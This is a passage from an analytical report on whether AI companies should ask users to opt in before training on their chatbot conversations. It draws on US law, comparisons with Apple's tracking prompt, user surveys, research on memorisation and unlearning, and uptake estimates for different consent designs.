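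Members of Congress have introduced bills to require opt-in consent. In 2024 Senators Peter Welch and Ben Ray Luján introduced the AI CONSENT Act, which would have required companies to get people's express informed consent before using their data to train AI. It lapsed when that Congress ended. In July 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would let people sue companies that train on their personal data without express prior consent. It will also lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

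Children under 13 have stronger protection. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) revised its rules on children's online privacy in 2025, it took the position that a company needs separate parental consent before it discloses a child's data to others for training AI. The rule contains much less about a company's own training, and nothing about teenagers.

For adults, the FTC relies on its general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024, its staff publicly warned that a company may be breaking the law if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a surreptitious, retroactive amendment to its privacy policy. A company that has collected data under a promise needs people's agreement to break that promise. This principle dates back to a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to pass on customers' details,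 then rewrote its policy and applied the new version to information it already held.

Anthropic's change looks fairly safe by this standard, because the company notified people directly and applied the new terms only to new or resumed chats. Resumed chats are the weakest point, since part of each dates from before the change. But the warning is non-binding staff guidance from before the FTC's change of leadership in 2025, and it doesn't object to opt-out terms for data that a company collects after announcing them.

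If the FTC did bring a case, the penalty could be severe. King and colleagues note that it has acted against three companies that trained AI systems on personal information, making them delete the algorithms as well as the data. One was Everalbum, a photo storage app that had built face recognition from its users' pictures. None of the three developed large language models, which would be far more expensive to delete.

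## Would an opt-in for chat training also get a low uptake?

An opt-in for chat training would probably get a low uptake, at least compared with the share of users whose chats AI companies can train on today. If a chatbot asked every user a plain question, with nothing selected in advance, between a quarter and a half would probably agree, which is close to the range for the ATT prompt. At most a tenth would turn on a setting that stays off until they find it, while most would leave on a toggle that is already on. These estimates are inferences from tracking rates, surveys and a few studies in which people gave their chats to researchers, because no AI company appears to have published the share of people who accept or refuse chat training in a consumer chatbot.

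### How far the comparison with tracking holds

The ATT prompt asks about other companies, most of which the user has never heard of, whereas chat training usually involves one company, which the user picked and which already has the conversation. That should raise uptake, because agreeing doesn't seem to share the data with anyone new. The advantage shrinks when the chatbot belongs to a larger group. Two of the five providers that Christakis studied move data between the chatbot and their other services as part of the product. Someone who trusts the chatbot may feel differently about the same company's search engine or social network.

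An AI company would also write its own request and want people to accept, which would raise uptake, perhaps by a lot. Apple wrote the fixed question in the ATT prompt and earned nothing directly when people tapped "Allow". It used a friendlier screen to ask for consent on its own behalf, and about twice as many people accepted that screen as the ATT prompt in the survey by Baviskar and colleagues. After the German case, a trustee will monitor Apple's commitments for seven years, according to Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* (2026). Nobody has that job for the settings screens of AI companies.

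Apple forbids apps to reward people for agreeing to tracking, but an AI company could offer more messages, a better model or a discount for opting in, which would also raise uptake. EU law limits such rewards because consent has to be freely given, and a large enough reward starts to look like a penalty for refusing.

People might opt in to chat training less often than to app tracking because they tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and quarrels. But the evidence that they consider chats more sensitive than tracking data is weaker than one would expect. In a survey of American ChatGPT users, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that people rated chats as more sensitive than emails or social media posts, but not significantly more sensitive than a record of the websites they had visited, which is roughly what the ATT prompt is about.

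The usual wording is also gentler than Apple's. OpenAI labels its switch "Improve the model for everyone", and Tom's Guide's *I checked the privacy settings of every major AI chatbot* gives Anthropic's label as "Improve Claude for everyone". Both labels mention the benefit but not the conversations, whereas Apple's question is only about tracking. A company that kept its present label on an opt-in would probably get more acceptances than one that asked, "May we train our models on your conversations?"

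Consent to chat training would also be broader than consent to tracking by a weather app, since it would cover every subject the person ever raises with the chatbot. Nobody can take a conversation back out of a trained model, either. Both differences should make careful people hesitate. But people would get only one request, which is unlikely to annoy them into blocking all requests, as the stream of tracking prompts may have done.

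### Apple's own prompt is the closer parallel

Most of these differences favour a higher opt-in rate for chat training than for tracking. Apple's Personalized Ads prompt is a good test of this, because it shares most of the features that separate a chat training request from ATT. Apple asks on its own behalf and about its own data. It also wrote the text and, according to 9to5Mac, tells people that personalised ads "help you discover apps, products, and services that are relevant to you". One answer covers all the Apple apps that carry these ads.

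Familiarity and kind wording were not enough to get Apple a high opt-in rate for its own personalised ads. MacRumors' *Apple's Internal Data Shows Many iOS 15 Users Turn Off Personalized Ads* (2022) reports that Apple told advertisers in a presentation that 78% of App Store searches on iOS 15 and iPadOS 15 in the first quarter of 2022 came from devices with personalised ads off. The other 22% is only slightly above the 10 to 20% that Apple gave the British regulator for the UK.

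9to5Mac wrongly inferred from the figure that 78% of users refuse when they see the prompt. The figure has the same flaws as the one Apple gave the British regulator, and the rate among people who answered was probably higher than 22%. Apple also had no reason to play down the refusals, because it was arguing in the presentation that search ads work nearly as well without personal data.

Apple's figure is the best real-world evidence of what happens when a popular company asks, in its own words, to reuse data it already has, and it is a reason to doubt that most people would agree to chat training. It may be too pessimistic a guide, since people may dislike advertising more than they dislike having their chats used to improve a chatbot. ChatGPT users also have some interest in ChatGPT improving. But this is a weak reason to agree, because the improved model goes to everyone, including those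 who refused, whereas only people who accept personalised ads get them.

### What ChatGPT users think of sharing their chats

Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 adults in the United States who use ChatGPT at least monthly. The core of the survey was a set of vignettes, short scenarios about what had happened to the person's ChatGPT conversations. A computer filled seven blanks in each scenario at random:

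- who received the conversations, such as a hospital, an insurance company or a big tech company
- where the recipient was based
- the purpose, such as training future AI models, personalising advertising or fighting terrorism
- which conversations the recipient got
- whether the person had been asked for consent in advance, merely informed, or not informed
- whether the conversations were anonymised
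- whether identifying details were removed

Each person read 30 scenarios and rated them from 0 to 100 on how appropriate they were and how concerning they would be to that person. Because the blanks varied independently, researchers can use the 9,000 judgements to estimate each feature's separate effect on the ratings.

Respondents were generally wary. The scenarios averaged 38 for appropriateness and 67 for concern. In a separate question, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, although 47% had used ChatGPT for health advice and 35% for personal finances.

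Not informing users lowered the appropriateness score by 4.2 points. Informing them without asking lowered it by only 0.4, which is not statistically different from asking. Leaving in identifying details lowered the score by 2.0 points, and skipping anonymisation lowered it by 1.4. The recipient and the purpose had no detectable effect. Training future AI models scored within half a point of both "improving user experience with AI" and personalised advertising.

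Tran and colleagues infer that people judge the sharing of chats by the procedure and not by who gets the data. That result may come partly from the study's method. ChatGPT users probably do care whether their conversations go to a hospital or an insurance company, but by the twentieth nearly identical paragraph, many respondents may have been scoring their general feeling about data sharing. The effects that did show up are also small. Scores varied by about 31 points around the average, and the largest effect is an eighth of that.

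The finding that asking is no better than telling gives only weak support to a company that prefers an opt-out with a notice, because in the scenarios the person "was asked" but their answer is left out. The conversations in the scenarios also "were shared with" someone, so no respondent judged the ordinary case of OpenAI training on its own chats. In that respect the survey resembles ATT more than chat training.

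The results still give a rough idea of how people would judge a careful version of chat training. The best procedure in the survey involved seeking consent, anonymising conversations and removing identifying details. If a big American tech company followed it and trained future models on all of a person's chats, the estimated effects would add up to an appropriateness score of about 42, below the neutral 50. If individual scores followed a bell curve, which they probably don't quite, about two in five would be above neutral.

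Another part of the survey is more encouraging for AI companies. The paper's abstract says respondents uniformly rejected giving up personal data for better services. That is true of search history, emails and access to their devices, where average willingness ranged from 17 to 37 out of 100, but not of chat history. Average willingness to give chatbots access to chat history was 63 in return for more personalised answers and 61 in return for a subscription worth $200 a month, perhaps because respondents thought the chatbot already had it. Willingness was lower for uses outside the chatbot, at 48 for improving search results and 33 for moderating their social media feeds.

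Respondents were no more willing when offered an expensive subscription than when offered better answers. This hints that a reward might add less than a company would hope, though the offers were hypothetical. Tran and colleagues added these questions after registering their study plan, so the results are best treated as exploratory.

### The figures that exist

The most relevant number would be the share of Claude users who opted in to training before Anthropic dropped its opt-in in 2025, but Anthropic appears never to have published it. Any later figures it releases will come from a toggle that is already on, so they won't show how many users would opt in.

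OpenAI must know how many ChatGPT users refuse. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, drew a sample of about 1.1 million conversations from OpenAI's own records and left out everyone who had opted out of training. Their account of the sampling lists the exclusion without saying how many people it removed. (It also means that what is publicly known about ordinary ChatGPT use describes people who left the setting on.)

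OpenAI has an opt-in for business customers. According to its *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, sharing is off until the owner of an organisation's account turns it on. Some customers who do so get free daily use of the models, up to 1 million tokens (pieces of text, each a little shorter than a word) on the larger models and 10 million on the smaller ones. OpenAI gives no uptake figure, but the free use suggests that it did not expect many customers to volunteer without an incentive. Even a published rate would only measure the decisions of account owners, because an owner's consent also covers whatever the organisation's own users have typed.

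More than 50% of users of Cursor, a programming tool built on AI models, have "privacy mode" switched on, which guarantees that nobody stores their code or trains on it, according to Cursor's *Security*. But the company forces the mode on by default for team members. If 40 of every 100 users were in teams, the total would pass 50% with only a little over 10 of the other 60 choosing the mode, or about one in six. If 20 were in teams, it would take more than 30 of the other 80. Without knowing how many users are in teams, we can infer little from the 50% figure about what individuals want.

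Researchers collected WildChat, a public dataset of 4.8 million conversations, by offering free access to GPT models to people who agreed to share their data, according to *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026). The dataset includes only people who agreed, and nobody counted the visitors who read the terms and left. It shows that a free service can collect many conversations, but it can't be used to calculate the share of visitors who agreed.

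Some studies have asked people to donate chats they had already had. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) draws on one from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Of 2,884 eligible workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, 767 (27%) finished the study and handed over their history. The rest include both people who objected and people who gave up on exporting the file, so a one-tap request would presumably do better. On the other hand, these workers do studies for money and were dealing with university researchers, so they may have been more willing to share than most users.

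People who have sensitive conversations with a chatbot aren't always less willing to share them. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, donated their logs after being allowed to remove anything they wanted to keep private. Users who disclosed more about themselves to the chatbot were more likely to donate, while those who used it most intensively were less likely. If the heaviest users were also less likely to opt in to chat training, the share of conversations a company could use would be lower than the share of users who agreed.

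The closest experiment to an active choice on chat training comes from Switzerland, and it found by far the highest uptake. Wildemann and Ambach (2026), in *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, built a chatbot that answers questions about upcoming referendums. After two or three questions, participants decided whether to donate their anonymised conversation to train an open-source Swiss model. Of the 205 people in the analysis, 91.7% agreed. Neither a label explaining how the project handled data nor a panel of settings for limiting how the data could be used made a difference. With only a short text and two buttons, 90% agreed. The donation was simulated, but participants learned that only afterwards.

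A few things inflate that number. About half the participants came through LinkedIn, universities and personal contacts, although those from a commercial panel agreed just as often. Another 86 people dropped out or failed an attention check, and if all of them had refused, the rate would be 65%. More importantly, participants were sharing only a few questions about a referendum, while a request from ChatGPT would cover years of conversation. One in six of those who explained their decision said in effect that the referendum data wasn't personal.

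The panel of settings gives a better hint about commercial training. Of the 102 people who saw it, 68% allowed academic research only, so about a third were open to anything beyond that, even though 92% of the group were willing to donate. Some of the 68% might have accepted a commercial request if it had been the only one on offer. But the gap between 92% and 32% is large enough to suggest that most of the goodwill was for the public project.

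The low-end figure comes from noyb, a European privacy group that campaigns against Meta's use of personal data for AI. noyb (2025) commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany, and only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI training. The survey covered social media accounts rather than chatbot conversations. Many people who don't want their data used would still tap "Allow" if a screen asked them nicely, so the 7% is best read as the share of enthusiasts.

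### Expected uptake under three designs

The table separates observations of what people do or say from the estimates for chat training. Each estimate is the share of adult users whose chats the company could train on if it asked once and offered no reward.

| Design | Evidence | Inference for chat training |
|---|---|---|
| Off, and hard to find in the settings | About 21% of American adults had found Apple's old switch to stop tracking; 7% of German Meta users want AI training on their data | 2 to 10% |
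| Neutral active choice | 38 to 50% accept the ATT prompt; about 22% of App Store searches came from devices with Apple's personalised ads on; about a third of the Swiss participants allowed more than academic use | 25 to 50% |
| Toggle already on, shown on screen | 79% of American adults were trackable under the old opt-out; 96% stayed on the list in the health survey experiment by Johnson, Bellman and Lohse | 60 to 90% |

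The iPhone figures offer a way to estimate how many people would use a hidden setting without being asked. According to American data from Kraft and colleagues, 78% of adults refused tracking in some way a year after ATT arrived, but only 21% had switched it off under the old rule. So roughly a quarter of those who would refuse when asked had found the switch and used it. If the same share of willing users turned on a hidden setting that allows training, uptake would be 10% if 40% of users were willing, and 2% if only the 7% of enthusiasts were. The lower half of that range seems more likely, because people take more trouble to stop something they dislike than to permit something they don't mind.

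In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) found that the design of ChatGPT's first opt-out from training discouraged everyone they interviewed from using it. People who opted out one way lost their chat history. The other way was a form that let them keep it, but the link to the form was buried in a help article. A company that put the link to an opt-in in a help article would technically comply with an opt-in rule but collect almost no chats.

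The neutral choice is the hardest to estimate because the evidence varies so much. The ATT rates come from real decisions, but about tracking rather than chat training. Apple's own prompt asks a more similar question, but its opt-in rate is poorly measured. The question in the Swiss experiment was almost exactly the right one, but it was asked on behalf of a different kind of organisation. A range of 25 to 50% fits the ATT rates and the Apple evidence reasonably well, along with the one-third of Swiss participants who would allow wider use. A rate above 60% or below 15% would be surprising.

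A neutral screen here means one with two equal buttons in random order and a sentence that mentions both the conversations and the training. If a company's own friendlier screen raised the odds of agreement as much as Apple's did in the survey by Baviskar and colleagues, the range would rise to 43–70%. Apple's disappointing results on real phones suggest that the real gain would be smaller.

Most of the evidence on preselected toggles comes from settings that people never saw, such as Apple's old switch. Everyone sees a toggle on a pop-up, like the one Anthropic used in 2025, so more people should refuse. In the pooled experiments by Jachimowicz and colleagues, making a choice opt-out instead of opt-in raised typical uptake from about 35% to about 65%. For a pop-up toggle, 65% would be a reasonable guess if people read the screen, but uptake will be nearer 90% if most of them are in a hurry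 to get back to their chat.

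## Would people who opted in know what they had agreed to?

Most people who agreed to chat training would know that a company would learn something from their conversations, but few would know much more. In a British survey of chatbot users, most had never heard that staff can read chats, and about half expected that deleting a chat would also remove it from a model already trained on it. If 40% of users agreed to training, perhaps one in ten of all users would have agreed and known the main facts.

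### What there is to know

Five facts seem material, in the sense that a reasonable person might answer differently after learning them:

- Staff or contractors may read some of the conversations.
- Agreeing can lengthen the time for which a company keeps the chats, from 30 days to five years at Anthropic.
- A model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training text.
- People who change their minds can stop future training, but they can't get their chats out of a model that has already learned from them.
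- Chats contain facts about other people, who haven't agreed to anything.

A company decides who can read users' conversations and how long to keep them, and could state each rule in a sentence. Whether a model could reproduce parts of a conversation, and whether they could be removed from the model after training, depends on how models work, and it is easy to overstate or understate either possibility.

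### How a model comes to repeat its training text

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more likely. Most of these adjustments combine into a general knowledge of language. But for some passages, the probabilities become so high that the model, given the opening words, will reproduce the rest.

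*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, where a model's weights hold a passage in some form, from extraction, where the model outputs that passage. People often confuse the two, but a model never outputs some of the text it has memorised. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the common test, which gives the model 50 tokens from a training document and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly.

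Fifty tokens is about 37 words, which is long enough that an exact match is unlikely to be chance. Suppose a model that had never seen a passage could guess each next token correctly half the time from knowing English. It would get five in a row right about 3% of the time, but 50 in a row less than once in a quadrillion attempts. Cooper makes a similar point against *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper that reported that models reproduced up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples). That figure counted matches of only five words, in generated text roughly a hundred times as long as the book, and the prompts were summaries of the passages they were meant to elicit. Cooper doesn't think memorisation is rare, and had earlier helped to extract an entire Harry Potter book, almost word for word, from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

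But a famous novel is a poor guide to what happens to a conversation, because the novel probably appears in the training data many times, whole and in quotations, while a chat usually appears once. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tested this more directly by planting secret strings in conversations used to train a model. Strings of rare tokens leaked the most, especially long ones. Other kinds leaked significantly only when the training data included them at 16 times the normal rate. So an ordinary exchange about dinner is probably safe, but a customer number or an unusual email address is more like the strings that leaked.

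*Hubble* (2025) inserted conversations into the training data of a set of small models built for studying memorisation. The models memorised the conversations but could not connect them with a description of the person speaking. A larger model might be able to.

A few people can face a serious risk even when the average risk is low. *TRAP* (2026) cites an audit of medical imaging models in which an attacker tried to tell whose records were in the training data. The attack did barely better than chance overall, but it worked almost perfectly for some patients, who came disproportionately from under-represented groups. A chatbot user who has a rare illness or writes in a less common language may face a similar risk.

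The risk also depends on the kind of training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries answers and receives scores for them. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) planted random strings in documents that a model used during this kind of training, then looked for signs that the model had stored them. The test scored 0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. A company that uses chats only to work out which answers deserve a high score therefore probably creates less of this risk than one that trains directly on the text, but both would call it "training" in a request for consent.

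Reinforcement learning can still make previously memorised text easier to extract. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) describes three models that had memorised email addresses from the published correspondence of Enron, a collapsed American energy company. Researchers trained them further on factual questions that contained no personal data, and the addresses became markedly easier to extract. The models never produced any of a set of decoy addresses that they hadn't seen, so they weren't guessing plausible ones. They also reasoned and refused requests about as well as before, so the usual pre-release checks would miss the change. The evidence covers one collection of emails and one type of personal detail. But if it generalises, the risk that someone accepts when they opt in may grow later, through training that doesn't use their data.

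At least one chatbot trained on real conversations has been accused of leaking people's addresses and bank details. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) recounts the case of Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot whose developers trained it on messages from the KakaoTalk app.

### Why a change of mind doesn't reach the model

Researchers call the removal of particular data from a trained model machine unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the term should keep its original, strict meaning. Call the full training data D and the part to remove F. Unlearning succeeds exactly if the updated model has the same distribution as a model trained from the start on D without F. (It is a distribution because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models.)

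The looser version allows a small difference. For every possible outcome S, it requires that

Pr[unlearned model gives S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model gives S] + δ

and the same with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an outcome that has a 1% chance under the retrained model can have at most a 1.1% chance under the unlearned one. If the outcome is printing somebody's phone number, the person is almost as safe as if the model had never seen it.

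Exact unlearning is "rarely attainable for large-scale models", according to Yoon and colleagues, and retraining a large model every time somebody withdraws would cost far too much. Many methods called unlearning instead lower the probability of certain answers, train the model to refuse, or filter its output. Developers often test them by asking about the supposedly forgotten material and counting how often the model fails to answer. Rephrasing the question, asking in another language or fine-tuning the model a little often brings the material back, because it was still in the weights.

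This is less alarming for a single user because one person's chats are a tiny fraction of the training data. A model retrained without them would behave almost identically, so the only thing worth removing is whatever the model stored word for word. Companies also replace their models often. If a company drops the withdrawn chats from its dataset, the next model won't learn from them directly, though it could still pick something up from text the old model generated. Withdrawal can therefore take effect slowly, as old models go out of use, but it can't work at all for a model whose weights the company has already published.

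### What chatbot users believe

Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 people in Britain who used a chatbot at least monthly. They kept the word "privacy" out of the recruitment text to avoid attracting people who already cared about it. One of the five authors works at Google.

Participants saw a mock-up of a settings screen and said what would happen if they opted out of training. 54% correctly said that the company would stop using their data but the model would keep what it had already learned. 36% thought that opting out would also remove what the model had learned, and 10% thought it would have no effect.

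Beliefs about deletion were less accurate. Of those asked, 43% thought that the patterns learned from their chats would leave the model immediately or within days if they deleted their chat history, and another 9% thought this would take weeks, months or years. Only 47% said the patterns would never leave. The answers for deleting a whole account were almost the same. Deleting chats was also the most common step people had taken to protect their privacy, at 31%, while 7% had opted out of training.

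Two other surveys asked about some of the same facts. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) questioned 906 weekly chatbot users in the summer of 2024, found by screening a representative sample of 3,270 British adults. For its *Survey* (2026), DuckDuckGo questioned 1,944 American adults, including people who don't use chatbots, between 17 and 27 June 2026. The table gives the share of people who said they knew or had heard of each fact.

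| Fact | Malki and colleagues | Grosse and Ebert | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies may train on chats | 76% | 36% | 47% (that most do so by default) |
| Users can refuse training | 29% | 14% | – |
| Courts or police can obtain chats | 46% | – | 25% |
| Staff can read chats | 40% | – | – |
| Information can stay in a model after its deletion | 52% | – | – |

The two surveys asked different things, which may explain the gap between the 76% and the 36%. Malki and colleagues first gave participants a simple definition of model training, because people in their pilot hadn't known what it meant, and then asked whether they had heard of companies training on chats. They suspect that many understood this as the ordinary use of data to improve an app. The answers about concern fit that suspicion, because few people seem to have connected training with one of its risks. Only 9% were quite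 or very concerned about companies training on chats, but 42% were concerned about somebody forcing a chatbot to reveal other users' personal data, which training can make possible.

DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, including a chatbot service that it advertises in the same article as the results. It ran the survey itself and published unweighted figures, though it used quotas for age, gender and region. Its results on awareness are in line with the academic surveys. Its finding that 58% of people are uncomfortable with AI companies training on their chats deserves more caution, since three quarters of the British participants were at most slightly concerned about the same practice. The two questions went to people in different countries, and DuckDuckGo has a reason to want a higher figure.

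Some people don't know what "training" refers to. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, asked 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support to rate various privacy controls, including an opt-out from training. One participant couldn't tell whether the data "trains only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot". Someone who thought it trained only their own chatbot could opt in hoping to make that chatbot more attentive, without realizing that they had agreed to help train everyone's.

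Participants felt less protected by the training opt-out than by any of the other eight controls. The odds of a higher rating for the opt-out were about a quarter of those for a button that deletes a conversation. Kwesi and colleagues say the opt-out drew attention to a threat that many people hadn't considered. That may be right, but the comparison is with the delete button, so it doesn't show that people would have felt safer with no control.

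### Agreeing without reading

A company could put the missing facts on the screen. In *Opting In?* (2026), Treiman, Ho and Kool tested something close to this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) describes earlier work by the same team, in which players who thought they were teaching an AI held out for fairer shares even when this cost them money.

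In the first new experiment, some participants could choose whether their decisions would train an AI, and some could read about how the training would work. Most opted in, and most chose not to read. Those who opted in without reading played like people who had heard nothing about AI, while those who read about the training rejected more unfair offers. The second experiment compared brief and detailed explanations. People spent about as long on each, and the detailed one changed their behaviour no more than the brief one did.

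The result on length is the most discouraging for an opt-in to chat training. If people spend the same time on a long text as on a short one, they either skim the long text or stop partway, so a company can disclose more without anybody learning more. The difference between readers and non-readers is harder to interpret because participants chose whether to read, and curious or suspicious people may both read more and reject more. Participants may also have seen little reason to read, since a few decisions in a game are much less personal than a year of conversations.

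Nezhad and colleagues studied people making this decision while they worked. Ten computer science students did office tasks on a copy of ChatGPT, such as summarising emails and searching a lease, without knowing that the study was about privacy. In the second session, a panel appeared whenever they tried to send a message containing names, addresses or similar details. The panel offered to disguise the details and included a shortcut for opting out of training.

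None of the students, who might one day build chatbots themselves, opened the privacy settings in the first session, even though the settings were in the same place as in the real ChatGPT. In the second session, when they were shown the panel, four opted out of training and five stayed in, most of them without giving a reason. The tenth barely used the chatbot. One student first said "I would opt out of this", then read a description like ChatGPT's own and decided to stay in. A study of ten students handling invented documents can't show how common any of this is, and everyone saw the panel second, when they already knew the tasks.

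### The five tests, applied to a request for chats

The request to test is the neutral screen assumed in the uptake estimates.

This request would disclose the central fact, that the company trains on conversations. It would leave out who reads the chats, how long the company keeps them and what withdrawal can't undo, but three or four short sentences could cover those. A company couldn't disclose the size of the risk, because no published research gives the chance that a particular person's chat will surface in a model's output, and that chance depends partly on later training that nobody has planned yet. Despite that gap, a careful request could pass the disclosure test.

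Most people who opted in would not understand what they had agreed to. In the survey by Malki and colleagues, 40% had heard that staff can read chats and 54% knew that opting out doesn't change what a model has already learned. At most 40% can have known both, and about 21% would have if the two kinds of knowledge were unrelated. If 40% of users agreed to chat training and knew as much as everyone else, between 9% and 16% of all users would have agreed while knowing both facts. That doesn't count whether they understood retention, memorisation or anything about other people. A good request would teach some users these facts when it asked for consent, but most participants in the ultimatum game chose not to read.

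Whether people can refuse freely depends on what they lose by refusing. They lose little or nothing by declining the ATT prompt, but a chatbot company could take away the chat history of anyone who declined training, and outside the EU no general rule prevents that. The timing of the request matters too, because people who are distressed and want help quickly will probably tap whichever button brings the chatbot back. Some of the people Kwesi and colleagues surveyed said that extra steps such as logins put them off in that state, and a consent screen would be another such step.

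A single yes would not be very specific. It would cover every subject and several kinds of training, some of which store more text word for word than others. In the Swiss experiment, most people who saw the panel of settings allowed only academic research, a distinction that a single button would have hidden. The yes would also cover conversations that haven't happened yet. Someone who agrees in January, when they use the chatbot for recipes, can't weigh what it would mean to share the questions they will ask during a divorce in September. Tracking consent also covers future activity, but the apps someone uses change less from month to month than the subjects they discuss.

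Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* (2026) describes how participants in research on human subjects can nearly always revoke their consent at any time, and understand that they can stop providing data. A switch that stops all further training meets that standard. But many users expect the switch, or the delete button, to do more than that, so a consent request can meet the standard and still mislead them about withdrawal.

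### The other people in the chat

Even a perfectly informed user can agree only for themselves. At work, 39% of the weekly users Grosse and Ebert surveyed had given a chatbot material they hadn't created, and 35% had done so in their free time. Customer complaints and forwarded emails are usually about other people, though not all such material is. A phone, by contrast, usually has one user, so consent to tracking mostly concerns the person who gives it.

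People aren't especially careful with other people's details either. In the first session of the panel study, eight of the ten students shared most of the sensitive information in their documents. One later withheld their own phone number and date of birth and admitted being less careful with somebody else's, "which is not good". Another felt the opposite way and didn't mind sharing their own details.

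Under European law, a user's consent can't cover a colleague they describe, so for the colleague's data the company would have to rely on legitimate interests, the basis that an opt-in is supposed to replace. The colleague has a right to object to this use but will almost never know about it. Legitimate interests isn't enough for a detail such as the colleague's depression, and the user can't give explicit consent on the colleague's behalf.

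People often talk about each other without permission, including to friends and doctors, and a rule against mentioning anyone to a chatbot would be absurd. But training adds a small chance that a detail will reach strangers. The results on rare strings suggest that this chance is highest for details that identify someone, such as an email address or account number.

### "Nobody reads the terms of anything"

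By these tests, nearly all online consent looks nominal, so one could object that training on chats shouldn't have to meet a standard that no other service meets. The evidence partly supports this objection. Malki and colleagues cite a British study in which fewer than 1% of people clicked through to a privacy policy, although 24% of their own participants said they had read one. In the ultimatum game, a longer explanation worked no better than a short one.

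People don't have to read the terms to know roughly what they are agreeing to. Someone who rents a flat without reading the lease still knows that they must pay rent and will lose money if they break the windows. Most leases contain what tenants expect, and the law strikes out many terms they wouldn't expect. Consent becomes nominal when the unread terms include something that would surprise people and matter to them. The ATT prompt does fairly well by this measure, because its question mentions other companies. A request to use people's chats would do badly if it mentioned only "improving the model", because human review and the limits of deletion would surprise many users.

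The objection also applies more strongly to opt-outs than to opt-ins. If people don't read, a user who leaves a preselected toggle alone has told the company even less than one who taps "Allow". So the possibility that consent is only nominal isn't a reason to prefer the opt-outs that most AI companies use now.

### A mistaken no

Refusals can be misinformed too. Most people who saw the ATT prompt in the YouGov survey wrongly thought it was about their location, so some of those who refused were refusing something the app hadn't asked for. People could be just as confused when they refuse chat training. One participant in the survey by Kwesi and colleagues feared that their words would turn up in other people's sessions "no matter what I do". That can happen, but it seems very unlikely for an ordinary conversation. If a claim that models can recite 85–90% of a book rests on five-word matches,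 it would frighten people into refusing for a bad reason.

Opting out can also give people false confidence. One student in the panel study opted out of training, switched off the chatbot's memory and then stopped disguising personal details, because the company had promised not to train on them. But opting out doesn't keep a chat off the company's servers. Staff may still read it for safety reasons, and a court can order the company to hand it over. People who opt out and then share more may be more exposed than careful users who agreed to training.

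It isn't clear whether people would be more or less likely to consent if they knew more. The student who read the description changed from no to yes, though the company's text may have persuaded more than it informed. DuckDuckGo presents its 58% as how people feel once they learn about training, but gives no figure for how they felt before. Neither Malki and colleagues nor Kwesi and colleagues tested a real request on people with and without an explanation, which would be necessary to count the mistaken yeses and mistaken noes.

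For the user, though, wrongly agreeing is riskier than wrongly refusing. Suppose two users answer wrongly in January and correct themselves in June. The one who refused has missed almost nothing, since everyone gets the improved model, and the company can start learning from their chats the next day. The one who agreed has five months of conversations in any models the company trained in the meantime, and a contractor may have read some of them. Most such users will never be harmed. The few who are will tend to be those whose chats contained something rare and identifying, and some of the harm may fall on people who were only mentioned in the chats.

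A mistaken yes to tracking matters less with time, because the profile goes stale as the person's interests change. A mistaken yes to AI training doesn't fade in this way, which is a reason not to count silence or confusion as a yes. It is a much weaker reason to welcome every refusal, because mistaken refusals add up. A single user's chats make no difference to a model, but if several million people decline because they misunderstood the question, the model may be worse for everyone who uses it. With tracking, each mistaken no costs the app money straight away.

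## What would be lost if most people declined?

If most people declined to let their chats be used for training, the largest AI companies would still have hundreds of millions of conversations to learn from. They would find it harder to spot rare failures, and the people who agreed might not be typical users. Tracking consent on the iPhone is a partial precedent. After most users refused tracking, advertising income fell and some small advertisers lost sales, but the supply of apps soon recovered.

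### What the industry predicted

Facebook's *Preparing Our Partners for iOS 14* (2020) warned that Audience Network, through which Facebook placed ads in other companies' apps, might become so ineffective on iPhones that it would not be worth offering. Levy (2020), a Facebook vice president, predicted in *Speaking Up for Small Businesses* that many free apps would have to start charging or leave the market. Levy also said that small businesses made over 60% fewer sales per advertising dollar when they couldn't use their own data to find customers, and that app publishers had lost more than half their revenue in tests without personalisation.

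Both percentages describe a complete loss of personalisation, and Levy expected only a move in that direction, so they are best read as worst cases. Fortune (2022) reported that in February 2022 the company, by then called Meta, forecast a cost to itself "on the order of $10 billion" for that year.

### The apps stayed

Cheyre and colleagues tested the prediction that apps would leave, and presented the results in March 2026. They collected data on every app in Apple's App Store and Google Play for eighteen months around April 2021. Google hadn't changed its rule, so Google Play shows roughly what would have happened in the App Store without ATT. For outcomes such as updates and ratings, they compared Apple apps with Google apps that had been similar a month before the change.

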